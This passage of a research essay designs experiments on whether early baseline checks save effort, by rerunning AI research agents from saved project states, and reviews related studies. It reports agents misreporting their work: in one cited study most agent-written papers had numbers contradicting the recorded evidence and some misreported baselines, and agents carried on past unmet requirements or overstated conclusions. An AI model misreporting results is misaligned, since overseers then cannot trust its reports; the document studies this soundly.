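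Comparing log hours gives the change in the geometric mean, which describes a typical project, but a lab needs the change in total hours. From METR's 2025 data, Lijo calculates a slowdown of 19% by the geometric mean and 24% by the total, after adjusting for the developers' forecasts.

For baseline checks, the two could point in opposite directions. In this invented example, the check adds 15 hours to short projects and shortens long ones by more than half.

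| | Hours without an early check | Hours with one |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 80 short projects | 50 | 65 |
| Each of 20 long projects | 1,000 | 400 |
| Total | 24,000 | 13,200 |
| Geometric mean | 91.0 | 93.5 |

Total hours fall by 45%, while the geometric mean rises by 3%. Researchers who analysed only log hours would conclude that the check makes projects slightly longer, although it saves the lab 10,800 hours.

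The organisers should therefore choose which average to use before the trial. If they want the total, they will probably need more projects, because a few very long ones can change it a lot. For example, if log hours are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, organisers comparing ordinary means would need about 550 projects per group instead of 315 to detect a 20% cut, and about 67 instead of 33 to detect a halving.

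## Rerunning the same project with AI research agents

A trial with human teams compares averages across different projects, because nobody can make a team forget a baseline result and start again. With an AI research agent, the organisers can save a copy of the project just before the baseline result arrives, including the files, the code and the agent's record of its work so far. They can then continue one copy with the result and another without it, which fills in both columns of the outcome table for the same project.

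Each of the two entries is only one possible outcome, because a language model picks its words partly at random and two identical copies soon diverge. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes a physics simulator in which a restored copy repeats the original run exactly unless a researcher changes something. A restored research agent may not repeat its run, so the organisers have to continue each copy several times and compare the distributions of results.

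| One saved project (invented) | Hours until the agent stopped, in six runs each | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| With the baseline result | 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 16 | 5 |
| Without it | 5, 8, 9, 12, 20, 30 | 14 |

Seeing the result saves an average of 9 hours on this project. In one run the agent saw the result and still worked for 16 hours, longer than in four of the six runs without it. We can't say how long that run would have lasted without the result, because the runs in the two rows aren't paired. But the runs do give an average saving for a single project, which a trial with people can't. With the average times with and without the result for each of 50 projects, the organisers could estimate the number of projects on which the check saves time on average.

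### The closest existing measurement

There appears to be no experiment of this kind on baselines. The nearest one, *RippleCP* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026), measured how much time a checkpoint saves when an agent crashes during a long task. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's work that it can return to if something fails.

Akewar and Ranjan took 12 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults, with four tasks from each of three open-source projects. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the model GPT-5.4, first worked through each task in three or four steps. The researchers then chose an early and a late point in each task and simulated a crash one step after each point. In one version, the agent resumed from a checkpoint at the chosen point. In the other, it restarted from the beginning for the early point and from the previous checkpoint for the late one. The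 agent worked until it considered the task finished, and hidden tests then checked the repair.

Akewar and Ranjan ran each pair of versions twice, in random order. They added a third pair at the five points where the faster version differed between the first two. This made 53 pairs, or 106 recovery runs. The main results cover the 10 tasks that the agent solved.

| | Recovery time with it | Recovery time without it | Time saved (95% interval) | Work protected |
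|---|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint | 100.8 s | 200.8 s | 100.0 s (72.4 to 131.1) | 156.5 s |
| Second checkpoint, one step later | 100.6 s | 99.5 s | −1.1 s (−9.5 to 8.4) | 41.8 s |

The times with a checkpoint include the roughly 4.4 seconds needed to make it. The work protected is the time the agent originally spent on the step that the checkpoint preserves. If the agent had to repeat lost work at its original speed, the savings would have been 156.5 and 41.8 seconds. But the first checkpoint saved 64% of the work it protected, and the second saved roughly none. Akewar and Ranjan's explanation is that the agent works out the solution again instead of replaying its lost steps, and the new route can be shorter.

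The amount of work protected is therefore a poor measure of work saved. It is easy to make the same error with baseline checks by estimating the savings from the hours left in the plan. Using the hours from one similar project has the same problem, because another run of that project might have taken half as long.

The 64% can't be applied as a discount to remaining hours, though, because the experiment measured how quickly an agent recovered when it always tried to finish the task, whereas a baseline check saves time by ending the work. The tasks were also short, with 74% of the work in the first step. The agent without the first checkpoint always had to start from nothing, so the results can't show whether that checkpoint was valuable because it came first or because it came early.

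At each step, the agent had also rated how important the step was. For the first checkpoints, these ratings had a correlation of −0.58 with the time saved. With ten tasks that could be chance, but it doesn't support asking the agent instead of running the experiment. At the late points, the saving varied between repeats by about 15 seconds, roughly as much as the average effect there. Akewar and Ranjan estimate that measuring an effect of that size at a single point would take about ten times as many repetitions.

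### How many repeats a project needs

Longer work varies at least as much. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, had Codex reproduce the results of four papers from their text and data, without the original code. Codex did this three times for each paper, with the same materials and instructions. All 12 runs finished, taking between 1.2 and 13.0 hours. Some of that range comes from differences between the papers, whose estimated typical times ran from 1.9 to 6.9 hours, but runs of the same paper still differed by about a factor of two. For one paper, the agent recorded 71 executions in the first run and later replaced 11 of them. In each of the other two runs, it recorded 12 and replaced none.

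If a factor of two is one standard deviation, σ is ln 2, or 0.69 on the log scale. Detecting a halving of the hours on one project then takes about 16 runs with the result and 16 without, according to the formula for trials with human teams. Detecting a 30% cut takes about 59 of each, and a 20% cut about 151 of each. This assumes that the hours after the copying point vary as much as the hours of a whole run, which nobody has checked. Three runs per paper also give only a rough estimate of σ.

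Estimating the average saving across many projects takes far fewer runs per project than estimating the saving on a single project. With P projects and m runs per project on each side, the standard error of the average saving in log hours is √((τ² + 2σ²/m)/P), where τ is the standard deviation of the true saving across projects. The table assumes τ = 0.5 (an invented value) and a budget of 160 runs.

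| Projects | Runs of each project | Smallest cut in hours the experiment could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 with the result, 1 without | 29% |
| 20 | 4 with, 4 without | 35% |
| 5 | 16 with, 16 without | 50% |

The figure for five projects is optimistic, because the normal approximation is poor with so few. Spreading the runs over many projects is clearly better for estimating the average. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) reports the same trade-off when copying a coding agent's runs partway through to get better training signals. With four copies per run, the trained model solved 36.2% of test tasks when the copies were taken at four different points, and 35.0% when all four were taken at one point. Each result comes from a single training run, so the difference could be chance.

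Repeats matter more when most of the saving comes from a few very long runs. In *PrimeScientist*, searches were 10 minutes shorter on average with the new planning system, or about 120 minutes in total across 12 searches, but the median was the same. The paper doesn't give the individual times, but a few long searches could easily account for this. If two searches had fallen from 100 minutes to 40 and the other ten had stayed the same, the mean would have dropped by 10 minutes and the median would have stayed the same. In that case, someone who timed only three of the original 12 searches, chosen at random, would have missed both long ones 55% of the time.

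Most continuations of a doomed project may end quickly, while a few drag on. If one in ten is very long, four repeats will include no long ones 66% of the time, and 16 repeats 19% of the time. *RESCUE* (2026), which concerns warnings that a robot is about to fail, uses a reasonable compromise. It ran four continuations from each saved state, then raised the number to 16 where the result was close to the dividing line. In a baseline experiment, the organisers could add repeats in the same way for projects where the check roughly breaks even, if they fix the rule in advance.

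### What agents do without being told

The saving also depends on what an agent does when nobody gives it a baseline. Most tests of research agents don't show this, because their instructions already specify the method to beat.

An exception is a pair of long runs by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who had written the papers set the questions without hinting at promising approaches, then graded the results and rejected both.

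One question was about controlling the personas of language models. The agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It scaled up its experiments, wrote a draft and got a poor score from an AI reviewer. It tested a rival method with the same training budget only after that review, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. This was in effect a late baseline check, but the agent still went on to finish the paper.

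The other question was about detecting when a model's data have changed. The agent tried six approaches and used small tests to reject them all within 14 hours. It spent the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that no such detector could work, which one grader called a "huge leap" from the evidence. An early baseline would have saved little time on these approaches, since the agent dropped each one within hours anyway, and it might even have caused more false stops.

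Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers and inspected 64 of the runs by hand. In 34 of them, the agent recognised that it had not met a requirement but carried on without fixing the problem. In one run, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had a method that beat the baseline on part of the data but lost to it when fitted to all the data. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent wrote the paper and described the shortfall in it.

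Lee and colleagues count this as a failure because the agent gave up on its assigned goal, but it may have been the right decision in terms of effort saved. There is no way to tell, because these were open problems and nobody knows whether the method could have succeeded. An experiment on early baselines needs projects where it is already known whether the method can succeed.

In *TraceML*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared people and AI agents in seven machine learning competitions on Kaggle. They counted a change of direction whenever an edit replaced the core model, the representation of the data, the training objective or the validation method. People changed direction in 25% of their edits, the agent Codex in 9%, and the agent MLEvolve in 58%. Both agents ran on the same small model, GPT-5.4-mini, so the software around the model must explain most of the gap between them. *Can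 AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists keeping to a research direction too rigidly and changing it too often as common failures, and describes a prompt that has agents write their own policy for when to change direction.

The agents in the Kaggle comparison also almost never returned to an earlier approach. Codex did so once in all its runs, and MLEvolve never did. The best human competitors returned to an earlier approach in 9% of the versions where they could have, and 78% of those returns ended with a better score than the version they had returned to. An agent that wrongly drops a method is therefore unlikely to try it again, whereas some of the academics Perignat and Fleming interviewed saved stopped projects for later students.

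### A design for the full experiment

About half the projects should be doomed and half sound, so that the experiment can measure correct stops and false stops equally well. The organisers can then reweight the results to match the true share of doomed projects, which has to come from another source, such as an inception cohort. Published comparisons are a risky source of projects because an agent may remember the result, such as the verdict on sparse autoencoder probes, or find it online. Unpublished projects avoid this problem, and so do constructed data sets. For these, the organisers plant a pattern that only the complicated method can exploit, and make a twin data set without it.

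Each project would then go through these steps:

1. The agent prepares the data and a first version of its method.
2. A separate program runs the baseline, and the organisers save the project before the agent sees the result.
3. They restore eight copies. Four get the baseline result and four get a neutral status message, so that both groups have the same interruption.
4. Every copy continues until the agent stops or delivers a result. It may run baselines of its own at any time.
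5. A grader who does not know which copies saw the result judges what each one produced.

Step 2 should happen when no training job is running, because a saved copy may not include running programs (Akewar and Ranjan's did not). The organisers also need to know that copying alone doesn't change how a project goes. In *RESCUE*, a restored state has to reproduce the original run. Runs with language models can match only on average, so the organisers could let some projects continue without copying and compare their hours with those of restored copies that got the neutral message.

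The agent must be free to stop. Kirgis and colleagues required a paper and offered no way to decline, which they suspect pushed one agent into writing up a negative result. In a baseline experiment, the instructions should say that a one-page note explaining why the method is not worth continuing is an acceptable way to finish. A session can also end without the agent having decided to stop. Lee and colleagues found that agents often quit with the work incomplete, and restarted them up to five times. The organisers should likewise restart the agent until it states in writing that it is stopping or has finished.

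Each run should have a generous time limit. Akewar and Ranjan allowed 30 minutes per run and the longest took under eight, so the limit never cut off a run. A fixed budget that every agent tends to use up would hide the saving. In one comparison in *PrimeScientist*, both systems had the same token budget per task. The new system made 112 research attempts across six tasks, compared with the other system's 158, but it used a substantial share of its tokens choosing what to attempt. Counting only the attempts would understate its token use. For the same reason, the measured effort of a baseline check has to include the tokens the agent uses to think about the result.

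With 20 doomed and 20 sound projects, the design needs 320 runs. There is a precedent for this scale, as *FML-bench* (2026) reports a comparison of research agents with 324 runs. Lee and colleagues' 135 papers took 1,943 hours to produce, or 14.4 hours each. At that rate, 320 runs would take about 4,600 hours, or five days with 40 running at once. In Kirgis and colleagues' two main runs, the agents spent about $1,200 or less each on model use. A third run, with GPT-5.6 Sol, used up its whole $3,000 in just over two days. At these rates, 320 runs would cost roughly $384,000 to $960,000, plus processors. That is $1,200 to $3,000 per run, whereas paying a person to continue a stopped project for 300 hours would cost about $6,600 at the rates in Si and colleagues' study. Smaller projects, like the replications that took a few hours each, would be much cheaper. The organisers should report tokens,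 agent hours, processor hours and money separately.

### Checking what the runs produced

Agents' own reports are too unreliable to show whether a method beat its baseline. In 85 of the 135 papers in *Into the Unknown*, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 15 papers misreported baseline results. A separate program should therefore score each final method on data the agent has never seen.

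*VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren et al., 2026) offers a good model for these reruns. Its agents had 16 to 24 hours and eight processors to improve an AI system, and could test it on validation tasks as they went. An isolated grader then scored the chosen version once on hidden tasks. The two scores sometimes ranked the agents differently. On a set of command-line tasks, the agent with the best validation score solved 13.5% of the hidden tasks, while another solved 22.4%.

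Some projects can't be judged by a single score and need human reviewers. If an agent saw the baseline early, its paper will probably discuss the baseline at more length, which would reveal the paper's group to the reviewer. Adding the same baseline table to every paper before review would reduce this problem. Relying on AI reviewers alone would be risky. In Kirgis and colleagues' runs, the AI reviewers agreed with the human graders in rejecting nearly every draft. But none of the drafts was good, so nobody could tell whether the AI reviewers recognised quality or rejected everything.

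Somebody also has to check the stopped runs for bugs. In one of Peng and colleagues' runs, an agent tried three times to continue training a model it had already trained, but each attempt started from random weights because the file path was wrong. On the third attempt, the model solved none of 50 validation tasks. With the path corrected and the same data and learning rate, it solved 12. Abandoning the approach after the third attempt would have been a false stop, and neither the timesheet nor the baseline comparison would have revealed the bug.

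### From agents to people

The saving measured with agents may be very different from the saving for human researchers. Agents have no careers to protect and no pride in a method they have spent years on. If career concerns and pride keep people working on weak projects, agents will stop sooner than people would, and the experiment will understate how many more hours people would have spent.

However, agents can persist too long for other reasons. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that models relied on their first attempts in research tasks and preferred their own output to better human work. Even without pride, an agent like that could spend days defending a losing method. In the Kaggle comparison, one agent changed direction much less often than people and the other much more often, so even the direction of the error is unclear. Yan and colleagues also found that a short planning prompt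 made an agent behave more like people on the points the prompt named. An agent's usual practice therefore depends partly on its instructions, which a published estimate should include in full.

Agent hours also can't be converted directly into human hours. An agent may finish in an afternoon what takes a person a month, but that ratio probably differs between reading, coding and waiting for a training run. A modest test would have people continue some of the same saved projects. If the projects that take agents longest also take people longest, agents could at least help identify the projects where an early check matters most.

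Findings about the methods should carry over to human researchers better than findings about behaviour. Whether an early loss to a linear probe predicts a final loss depends mainly on the method, the data and the quality of the tuning, and less on who does the work. If an agent continues after a bad baseline result and the method then wins on hidden data, stopping would have been a mistake for a person too, provided the person could have found the same solution, but if every agent fails, a better researcher might still have succeeded. An experiment with agents is therefore more likely to undercount false stops than to overcount them.

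A laboratory that already gives whole projects to agents would worry about whether the results hold for the next model, rather than for human researchers. Several of these experiments used GPT-5.4, which is now several releases old. The organisers could continue the saved projects again with each new model to see whether the checks save more or less effort as agents improve. They would have to keep the verdicts private, because a later model might otherwise learn from its training data which projects were doomed.
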